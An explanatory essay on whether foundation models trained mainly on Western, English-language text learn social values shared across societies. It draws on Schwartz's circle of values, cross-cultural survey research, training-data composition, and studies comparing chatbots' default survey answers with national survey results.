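# Do foundation models trained mostly on Western data learn social values shared across societies?

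## Values, norms and what the question asks

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Much of the text they learn from is in English and comes from Western countries, but people in other countries also ask them about family, work, and right and wrong.

Researchers disagree about what values such a model learns from its training. Some hold that it absorbs the norms behind social behaviour from ordinary text, without anyone deliberately teaching them. Others hold that it absorbs mostly one region's values. Both sides draw on decades of research in cross-cultural psychology measuring how far human societies share values. Many of the questionnaires that researchers now give to models come from that field.

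Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers, ratings by people or other AI models, and written principles. A lean toward one society's values could therefore come from the documents, the raters or the people who wrote the principles.

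### One family and four terms

Take a woman of twenty-six whose parents want her to come home and run the family pharmacy. She would rather accept a job abroad.

A value is a general goal that a person or society treats as more or less important. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates this research, counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. Values can conflict, as they do for the daughter, whose independence draws her abroad while respect for her parents draws her home.

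A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a situation, usually backed by approval or disapproval. One example is that a grown child does not refuse her parents over the family business, which neighbours in some towns would enforce. Schwartz points out in *Basic Human Values* that norms apply to particular actions and situations, while values apply across them. One value can therefore support quite different norms, as when respect for parents may mean obeying them in one place and phoning them every week in another.

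Value priorities are how a person or society ranks values. The daughter ranks independence above obedience, and her parents do the reverse. Value structure is the pattern of which values people tend to hold together and which conflict. Among many families like hers, people who care a great deal about obedience will tend to care about custom too, and less about adventure.

In survey data, priorities appear as averages and structure as correlations between values, and either can change without the other. If everyone in a country rated "honouring parents" one point higher, the national average would rise by a point, but its correlations with other values would not change. Two societies can therefore disagree sharply about what the daughter should do and still have the same value structure.

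### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. In 2012 Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, divided the same range of values more finely, into nineteen.

| Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values in the refined theory |
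|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
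| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Unchanged |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

Two additions complete the nineteen: face, between power and security, and humility, between conformity and benevolence.

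The values in the table form a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. In the ten-value version, conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Schwartz first drew them differently and changed the theory when it didn't fit the data. The circle reflects what happens when people act on their values. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a single act can serve both. If the daughter goes home, she serves conformity and tradition, since both involve putting outside expectations above her own wishes. If she goes abroad, she serves self-direction and stimulation. No single act serves all four, because taking up what is new interferes with keeping up what is old. The boundaries between neighbouring values are partly a matter of convenience, like the boundary between blue and green.

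Two axes summarize the circle. One contrasts openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The other contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

The circle also predicts that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions round the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with answers from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more importance to universalism and hedonism tended to agree, while those who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to disagree.

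### How widely people share the pattern

To test the circle, researchers ask people in one country to rate several dozen specific values, such as "obedient" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their own lives. Respondents do not see the circle. The researchers compute the correlation between the ratings for every pair of values and use a program to plot the values as points on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. Then they check whether the points fall into the predicted regions in the predicted order.

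Schwartz first did this at scale in *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), with samples from 20 countries, and found that the ten values meant much the same thing in most groups. By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries, 25,863 people in all. The axis from openness to conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples and the other axis in 94. The item "honoring parents and elders" bears directly on the pharmacy. People differ in how much weight they give it, but it fell in the conformity region in 93 percent of samples and in a neighbouring region in nearly all the rest.

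The evidence for the exact order of all ten values was weaker. Only ten samples matched that order perfectly, though nearly all came closer to it than expected by chance. Western samples matched it better than samples from East Asia and South America.

The largest recent test is *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021). It used a less abstract questionnaire, in which 53,472 respondents rated how much each of 57 short portraits of people was like them. On the map built from all 49 groups, weighted equally, the nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's own map with the overall one, using a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match, and counted anything above 0.90 as a fit. All 49 groups fit on the dimension that separates personal from social concerns. On the dimension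 that separates growth (self-direction and universalism, for instance) from self-protection (security, conformity, power), 40 groups fit, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed.

Value priorities also have a common core across societies, which is more surprising. Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001) compared average rankings in representative or near-representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence came first in all three sets, with self-direction and universalism close behind, and power came last. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide one. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that every society strongly encourages loyalty and help among close members because groups fall apart without them, while open pursuit of power over others tends to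 damage the group.

Nearly every human sample ranks kindness near the top and power at the bottom, so if a chatbot's answers do the same, that ranking alone is not evidence of a Western lean. The useful measure is how far the chatbot's ranking departs from the common one.

### Where the pattern weakens

The departures follow a pattern. In all of Schwartz and Bardi's black African samples, both teachers and students ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually low scores. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same ranking, which gives the daughter's parents the stronger case.

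The questionnaire may be part of the problem. Rating abstract nouns on a nine-point scale is a strange task for many people, and Schwartz and Bardi judged the data from six samples, including ones from Nigeria and Uganda, partly unreliable. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues used portraits of people instead in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, and the responses from a representative South African sample of 3,210 and from 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14 were close to the predicted circle. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-portrait version to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

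Critics answer that the method flatters the theory. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, note that the mapping technique is biased toward showing circles, and that reading the maps involves a good deal of judgement. They used a stricter test, in which the correlation between two values has to follow from the angle between them. In its simplest form the rule is

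r(θ) = b₀ + b₁ cos θ

so that correlation falls steadily from next-door neighbours (small θ) to opposites (θ = 180°). They collected 318 tables of correlations, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters of similar tables. Three clusters fitted the circle well. Even this test says little about much of the world, since only eight of the 318 tables came from sub-Saharan Africa and six from southern Asia.

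Strack and Dobewall raise a more specific objection in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*. They measured how much of the variation in people's answers fell along the axis from growth to protection in 33 European countries. The share was 22 percent in Austria in 2002 but under 5 percent in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia. It tended to be higher in more economically developed countries (a correlation of 0.76), and in poorer countries the circle of values flattened into an ellipse or nearly a line. Schwartz and Cieciuch found a weaker form of this pattern in their 49 groups, and suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose personal growth goals.

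The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Schwartz (2022) argues that people everywhere feel the conflict between openness and conservation, and there is strong evidence for some such opposition. The conflict between the daughter's wishes and her family's is partly one between personal and social concerns, an opposition that held in all 49 groups. But the separation between, for example, tolerance toward all people and deference to one's elders is weaker in poorer countries, so a model that produced a perfect circle for every country would fit the theory better than people do.

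A list of values drawn up by psychologists may leave out what other cultures care about. Schwartz anticipated this problem and invited local researchers to add values they thought were missing, which they did in 19 samples. Almost every addition fell within the region of an existing value, as chastity did with tradition. This is decent evidence that the list omits little, although he concedes that his samples cover only literate societies. In the later study, 890 of the 53,472 participants lived in Africa.

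### The other yardsticks

Schwartz's questionnaires are the most common measure of values in cross-cultural work. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used them, compared with 10 on moral foundations and 13 on filial piety, the duty of children toward their parents. Studies of AI models use several other instruments, which do not all measure the same thing.

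The World Values Survey (WVS) has polled nationally representative samples on their values and beliefs since 1981 and is the usual human benchmark for models. Most of its questions concern attitudes, such as how important God is in one's life, whether divorce can be justified, and whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal. In a planning document published by the European Social Survey (2023), the researchers who proposed that survey's values questions complain that most value research had produced piecemeal results because its questions had no theory behind them.

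The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten indicators from the WVS to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, deference to parents and authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Sweden scores high on both secular-rational and self-expression values, while the United States is much more traditional than most of Western Europe, so "Western values" cover a range of positions on the map.

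The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built his dimensions from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. Of the current six, power distance (how far people accept unequal authority) and individualism matter most for the pharmacy. His scores describe countries, not individuals. Dülmer notes that researchers still dispute whether the values that characterise societies differ in kind from those that characterise individuals. In the moral foundations questionnaire, by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, people report which considerations count when they judge right and wrong. The original version scores care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

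A "5" from a Japanese respondent and a "5" from a Brazilian may not express equally strong feelings. This makes it risky to compare countries' average scores, but it mostly doesn't affect comparisons of how their values are structured. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested for this problem and found that most values had the same meaning across groups but that the score levels were not comparable, so they declined to publish national norms. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, describe the same difficulty with European Social Survey data. Claims that a model's answers are closest to those of one country therefore rely on human scores that are not fully comparable between countries.

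The term for the suspected bias, WEIRD, also comes from psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists had been making claims about all of humanity based on an unusual group, people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They cited a count showing that 96 percent of subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12 percent of the world's people. AI researchers adopted the term because training text over-represents much the same societies.

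### Three claims in one question

Asking whether a model has learned shared values involves at least three different questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

The shared structure claim is that a model has learned how values relate to one another in most societies. If so, when it answers a questionnaire as many different characters, those who value honouring their parents should also value obedience and custom, and care less about excitement. Testing this requires correlations across many answers, and researchers have begun to test models for the circle of values in this way.

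The cultural knowledge claim is that a model can correctly describe how a particular society's values differ from others'. For example, it should correctly predict the direction and rough size of the difference between how people in Denmark and in Ghana would judge the daughter if she stayed abroad. Researchers often test this with country prompting, in which they tell the model to answer as a person from a named country.

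A model also has default values, which it expresses when nobody has specified a country, person or role. When the daughter types her problem into a chatbot without saying where she lives, the advice still favors one choice over another. The claim at issue is that this preference matches a particular society's values, and people usually suspect that society is a WEIRD one.

A model might describe Danish and Ghanaian opinion accurately and still advise every user who doesn't name a country to follow their own path. Another model might have memorised published survey averages, and so correctly state how many people in a country put obedience first, but simulate individuals from that country with implausible combinations of values, such as equally strong desires for risk and rule-following.

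Because the circle is roughly the same in most places, a model could in principle learn it from American text alone, so good structure is not evidence of broad cultural learning. Such a model would correctly link honouring parents with obedience but would not capture how much more weight students in Ghana give to both. A model's defaults also don't have to follow from what it learned in pretraining. Developers could use post-training to make it side with the parents, and its knowledge of how Danes and Ghanaians differ might not change.

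## Why predicting text might teach social norms, and why Western text might not be enough

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next word of each document, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true next word more probable. Developers do not give the model a list of customs, but it might learn social norms anyway. People mostly act as the norms around them require, and they write about what they and others do, so the norms leave regular patterns in the writing. A model that captures these patterns predicts the text better than one that misses them, so training on trillions of words pushes the model toward capturing them, including ones that no document states as a rule.

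A sentence about the daughter from the pharmacy might begin, "Her parents had already ordered the new shop sign, so when the job offer came from abroad, she ..." A natural continuation is "hid the letter". If "her landlord" had ordered the sign, hiding the letter would be odd, and "gave notice" would fit better. Neither version mentions a duty, but the continuations differ because writers and readers know that a daughter owes her parents an explanation she does not owe her landlord.

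Some invented figures show how this affects training. Suppose writers have her hide the letter 20 percent of the time in the version with parents and 2 percent of the time in the version with a landlord, and that the two versions are equally common. A model blind to the difference can do no better than guess 11 percent for both. Training penalises the model by

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to what actually came next. On the question of whether she hides the letter, the blind model pays 0.50 bits per sentence on average, and a model that knows both rates pays 0.43. That gap is small, but it recurs across a vast number of sentences about families. A crude link between "parents" and secrecy would close part of it. That link would fail in a story where the parents had been urging her to leave, so there is some pressure to learn what the secrecy is about.

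The argument shows less than its supporters sometimes want. The model learns how often these particular writers have daughters hide letters, and the rate might be 5 percent or 50 percent in a different collection of documents. Predicting that she hides the letter also doesn't imply any judgment about whether she should.

### Early evidence

Researchers first saw this kind of learning in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the other words that appear near them. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined embeddings made from a huge collection of web text. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Male names were closer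 to career words, while female names were closer to family words. An occupation's association with women correlated at about 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

The program could learn all of this without anyone writing it down as a fact, which supports the argument for implicit learning. But the names and job statistics are American, so the result is also early evidence that embeddings absorb the habits of a particular society.

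In *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do* (2022), Patrick Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and colleagues looked for moral judgements in a version of BERT, a language model from Google. They used the model to turn phrases describing actions into numbers, and found that the direction along which the phrases varied most ran roughly from things one should do to things one should not. A phrase's position along it agreed well with people's ratings, although nobody had trained the model to judge actions. However, the method gives each action only one position, while people in different societies would place "refuse your father" at different points, so it could not separate a shared morality from a regional one.

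### Acting as completing a pattern

The most developed version of the argument is in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper first proposes modelling people as if each had a language model in the brain. In this theory, people decide what to do by working out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, rather than by weighing up benefits. They then answer a question from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

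In symbols, the action is a draw from a prediction:

a ~ p(· | o, z)

Here o is what the person observes, z is the memories and intermediate thoughts she has in mind, and p is her pattern-completing network. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the banana becomes more likely. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden also makes the banana more likely, but it changes what she does in many other situations involving apples too.

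The 2026 extension, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, adds a variation with a plate instead of the banana. Alice doesn't need a reminder that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in p.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. People can put explicit norms into words, as laws and proverbs, and these guide behaviour when someone brings them to mind. For a chatbot, that means putting them in the prompt. Implicit norms are hard to put into words precisely. They are learned from repeated examples and stored in long-term memory, which for a model means its weights. One example is how close to sit to someone during a conversation. Leibo and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which Japanese people sat farther apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between, yet few people anywhere could state the correct distance. The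 two kinds of norm can conflict, as when everybody drives at 75 miles per hour on a road with a posted limit of 65. Leibo and colleagues argue that people usually follow the implicit norm in such cases, and compare this to the finding that retraining a model changes its behaviour more reliably than instructing it does. If they are right, telling a chatbot to answer as a Ghanaian may move its answers only part of the way towards a Ghanaian's, because the instruction adds a line to the prompt but doesn't change the weights, which the whole training collection has shaped.

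They offer an example of implicit learning in machines. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but not stray phones. Language models already treat the two differently without anyone having written the rule, because they have learned which objects people tend to want back. This is a fair point, but wrappers and phones are an easy case because most societies agree about them, which isn't true of the pharmacy case.

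The main argument for the theory is that it assumes less than its rivals. They explain norms through rewards and punishments, so the theorist has to say in advance what people want. In Leibo and colleagues' account, wants come from the same learned patterns as everything else. That is a reason to take it seriously as a theory of people. To extend it to models, Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture and a language complete everyday patterns in much the same way, and that a model trained on enough of that culture's text can therefore stand in for it.

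The assumption concerns one culture at a time. Leibo and colleagues also hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary, like the side of the road people drive on, and differs between societies. In the 2024 paper, they allow that every society may need a few norms, such as limiting harm within the group, but they take no position on whether this is true. Their theory therefore strongly supports implicit learning but gives little support to the idea that what a model learns is universal. It implies that a model trained mostly on American and European writing learns what Americans and Europeans find appropriate.

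### What Western text could teach

The strongest argument for Western text is that if most societies share the same structure of values, American diaries, sermons and advice columns already contain it, and text from elsewhere would mostly repeat it. But Strack and Dobewall found that within Europe this structure is clearer in richer countries, so Western text might teach a tidier version of it than many people live by.

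The argument for the cultural knowledge claim is that Western text is partly about other places. It includes ethnographies, novels by immigrants, foreign news, and forum posts by people arguing with their parents about the same problem the daughter has. Much English text also comes from India, Nigeria and the Philippines. Training data includes material from other governments as well. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, all found in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text made for training models. This is good evidence that few countries are entirely absent, but weaker evidence about norms, since a government news agency rarely reports what a mother says when her daughter refuses to come home.

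### What text leaves out

People seldom write down what everyone knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In the web text they examined, "murdered" appeared almost three times as often as "inhaled", so a program that used word frequency to estimate how often things happen would estimate that people are murdered more often than they inhale. Norms should be underreported for the same reason. For example, if every child in a society greets her father before sitting down, a novelist there has little reason to mention it.

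But people do write about breaches of norms. A model can learn more about the norm of greeting from "She sat down without greeting him, and the room went quiet" than from many accounts of uneventful dinners. Reporting bias is therefore probably a modest problem for societies with a large literature, where somebody has described nearly every kind of breach, but a serious one for societies with little writing.

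Outsiders fill some of the gap, because they notice things that local people find too obvious to mention, but a model may then learn the outsiders' impressions. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that every language model is a model of some variety of language, which they define by who produced the texts, in what setting and in what period. By this reasoning, a model trained mainly on American writing about Ghanaian families learns how Americans write about them. They also warn that models trained on unrepresentative text may serve under-represented groups less well and repeat stereotypes about them to everyone else.

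Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, goes further, arguing from anthropology that values emerge through social practice and that developers cannot simply extract them from behaviour. She draws on the distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records only that an eyelid contracted, while a thick one includes whether it was a twitch, a signal or a parody of someone else's signal. She also uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of the Balinese cockfight, where men bet large sums at even odds on visibly outmatched birds. The bets express loyalty and protect a man's standing, but they look irrational to an observer who doesn't know this. She adds that anthropology made mistakes similar to those of AI developers when it served colonial administrations, and that AI research is about where anthropology was in 1920.

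This criticism applies most strongly to systems that infer values from clicks or ratings. It is weaker against learning from text, because text can include explanations of what behavior means, as in Geertz's essay or in novels where characters say what they meant by a wink. But these explanations are limited by who wrote them. Geertz was an American visitor, so a model trained on his essay learns one outsider's interpretation of Bali. Schmer-Galunder's argument is also conceptual, so we cannot use it to estimate how much a given model misses.

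Text also contains both sides of most dilemmas. Learning to predict both the daughter's letter and her father's reply doesn't determine which side a model will favour when a stranger asks for advice. According to Leibo and colleagues' theory, a chatbot often lacks information about who is asking, where they live or why they want to know, so it must complete the pattern for an unspecified person in an unspecified place. They blame this for the bland, corporate tone of many chatbots, and suggest supplying the user's region and social role. Without that information, default values would depend on the kind of speaker that training has made most likely, and developers choose much of that speaker's character in post-training.

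People often express the approval and disapproval that enforce norms without words, for example by frowning or by not inviting someone. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) point out that facial expressions and gestures are missing when people interact with language models. They accept that models absorb many signals about norms in training, but argue that researchers have paid too little attention to cultural conventions and that existing models mostly reflect Western values because their data is Western-centred. For example, they describe a model that recommends an evening at a bar to someone living where alcohol is banned. Outdated text can also be a problem, since a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic documents could still treat working from home as unprofessional.

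Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer, because on their theory a sanction works by conveying information. If a friend complains that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, you learn how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the complaint. Gossip and outrage are plentiful online, so text records loud sanctions well. Quiet sanctions are harder to capture, and recognising them takes local knowledge. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public until her hosts made them much stronger. If someone who is present can miss such warnings, a written account may well omit them.

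Conduct might instead come from experiencing consequences. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which copies of an agent choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule. An agent that learns from experience ends up choosing each option about as often as people reward that option, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. Brennan, Lo and Zhao experimented with small neural networks and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. If norms require this kind of feedback, post-training and the norms of the people who rate a model's answers should matter more than pretraining.

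### What the training text contains

Some well-known models were trained mostly on English. OpenAI reported in 2020 that 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Meta reported in 2023 that Llama 2's data was 89.7 percent English, and that German, the next largest identified language, made up 0.17 percent. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 listed 8 percent of the data as multilingual text, but much of the rest was mathematics and computer code. Developers of the leading commercial models now rarely publish such breakdowns, so public collections of text are the best guide to what is available.

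The English part of FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mid-2013 to mid-2025, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. FineWeb-2 covers other languages, with over 3 trillion words across 1,868 combinations of language and script. The units differ, but there is probably more text in English than in all the other languages combined. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, an older multilingual collection, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. That is about five novels' worth of text for a language with tens of millions of speakers.

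Most of these collections draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages for well over a decade. Its statistics group pages by the ending of their web address and give each group as a percentage of the pages crawled that year. The 2026 figures cover only the early part of the year.

| Address ending | 2015 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net (no region) | 76.47 | 48.68 | 44.95 |
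| Europe | 4.69 | 28.61 | 29.70 |
| Asia | 0.81 | 7.16 | 8.89 |
| South America | 0.51 | 2.18 | 2.97 |
| North America | 0.84 | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| Oceania | 0.85 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Africa | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Asia's share has grown more than tenfold since 2015, while Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, still has well under one percent. The low figure for North America is misleading because most American sites use .com. Europe's share includes Russia, which is not usually considered Western. In 2026 Russia's .ru had 4.56 percent of pages, slightly more than Germany's .de and over twice as many as Britain's .uk. Common Crawl says that English is over-represented, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

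Llama 2's training text contained a far larger share of English than the web does, but how much larger depends on how one counts the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which uses speaker counts for 2024, estimates that 20.08 percent of web pages are in English and 19.04 percent in Chinese. Part of the gap arises because OBDILCI counts pages instead of sites, and it estimates that a multilingual site has pages in five languages on average. In its figures for the million most visited sites, Chinese drops to 2.77 percent.

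The mix of languages in training data is a poor measure of the mix of cultures. English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, and a Swahili page may be a machine translation of an American one. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets by country, shows that one or a few countries dominate the data for some widely used languages, while the data for others is more spread out. Adding languages helps somewhat. When *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared English image captions with an equal mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones, the distribution of countries mentioned changed, but economically prominent countries still accounted for a large share of the mentions.

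The kind of writing also matters. The English web collection C4 leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news, and patents from any country contain little about family life. Fiction shows people dealing with one another, but there is less of it. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists 1.28 billion tokens for BookCorpus, a set of unpublished novels, against 156 billion for C4. The available statistics count languages and web addresses, but a better measure of cultural share would count how much members of a society write about their own everyday lives.

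### What each view predicts

On the shared-norms view, a model can learn what most societies have in common from any large body of text, while on the regional view, it mostly learns the values of the societies that produced the text.

| Test | Shared-norms view | Regional view |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among values | The common pattern appears, whatever the language | The pattern appears in its Western form, even when the model plays people from places where it is looser |
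| Answers for a named country | Differences between countries have the right direction and rough size | Answers stay near Western ones or turn into stereotypes, especially for countries with little text |
| Answers with no country named | Close to the ranking common to most societies | Closer to the United States or Western Europe than to that common ranking |
| More non-Western training text | Little change in how values relate | Default values and knowledge of the added societies both change |

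A model could fit the shared-norms column in the first row and the regional column in the third.

Leibo and colleagues' theory does not clearly support either view. It implies that a model's answers should shift with any cue about who is speaking and where, and that an instruction alone should shift them less than retraining does. Without such cues, the answers should reflect whichever speaker post-training has made the default. The theory also implies that a model could learn an unfamiliar group's norms from examples of what its members approve and condemn.

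A model that ranks kindness high and power low would fit every view, so questions on which societies disagree are more informative, such as how much weight a grown daughter should give her parents' wishes. If a model answers as Americans do when no country is named, that supports the regional view. If it still gives the American answer when asked how Ghanaians would respond, it also lacks the cultural knowledge that the shared-norms view expects.

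## How models' default answers compare with national surveys

Researchers usually test a model's default values by giving it questions from an international survey without naming a country. They then measure how much its answers differ from people's answers in each country, and say that the model most resembles the country where the difference is smallest.

The calculation can be very simple. For one question, a measure of similarity is

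s = 1 − |m − c| / R

where m is the model's answer, c is the country's average answer and R is the number of answer options. The table applies it to three questions like those in the World Values Survey (WVS), with invented figures for two countries.

| Question | Model | Country A | Country B | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? (1 = not at all, 10 = very) | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
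| Can divorce be justified? (1 = never, 10 = always) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Making my parents proud has been a main goal (1 = agree strongly, 4 = disagree strongly) | 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The model's answers have an average similarity of 0.88 with country A's and 0.57 with country B's, so they are closer to A's. But its answer on divorce is more permissive than the answers from either country, and it would still be closer to A's if it were more permissive than those of any population on Earth. The question about parents, which matters most to the daughter from the pharmacy, contributes least to the gap between the two averages.

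National averages also hide disagreement. If half of a country answered 1 and the other half 10, the average would be 5.5, and a model that answered 5 would look like a close match although nobody there gave an answer near 5. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing the probability that a model gave to each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these two distributions, so identical distributions score 1 and the score falls as they overlap less.

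Another approach places the model on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked models the ten survey questions behind the map, which cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children. A statistical procedure finds the two dimensions that best summarise how people's answers differ, and the same calculation turns a model's ten answers into a point on the map.

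The prompts in these studies tell the model that it is an "average human being", a "typical person" or something similar. This wording is ambiguous because the model might give its own default answer or estimate what most people in the world would say. An accurate estimate would lean toward Asia, where most people live.

### The first results

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

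The model's answers were most similar to Americans' answers, but still not very similar. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. The model was closer to Americans because it leaned the same way, but more strongly. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, compared with 0.8 percent for the model, which mostly answered that it depends on the situation.

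Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, tested whether the similarity between people's answers and a model's falls steadily with cultural distance from the United States. They used the distance scale from *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020). The culturally further a country was from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. Distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance between countries. Models' responses to psychological measures were also outliers compared with people's, so even the closest human population was not a close match.

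In a study published in a journal in 2024, Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This is probably the best-known result in the field, and several later studies reuse the study's ten questions.

### Newer models

The lean persists in models from 2026. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the map. They also tested other recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, on WVS questions outside the ten map items. With standard prompts, including the "typical human" one, the models predicted British answers fairly well and answers from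 less represented countries much worse.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Most were small or dated from 2024, though the set included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half.

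The ten models differed widely on the traditional-secular axis, from −1.72 (more traditional) for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 (more secular) for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Western countries are also spread out on this axis, so "Western" describes the models' shared position only loosely. Several Latin American countries also score fairly high on self-expression, which is consistent with the presence of South American countries on Durmus and colleagues' list.

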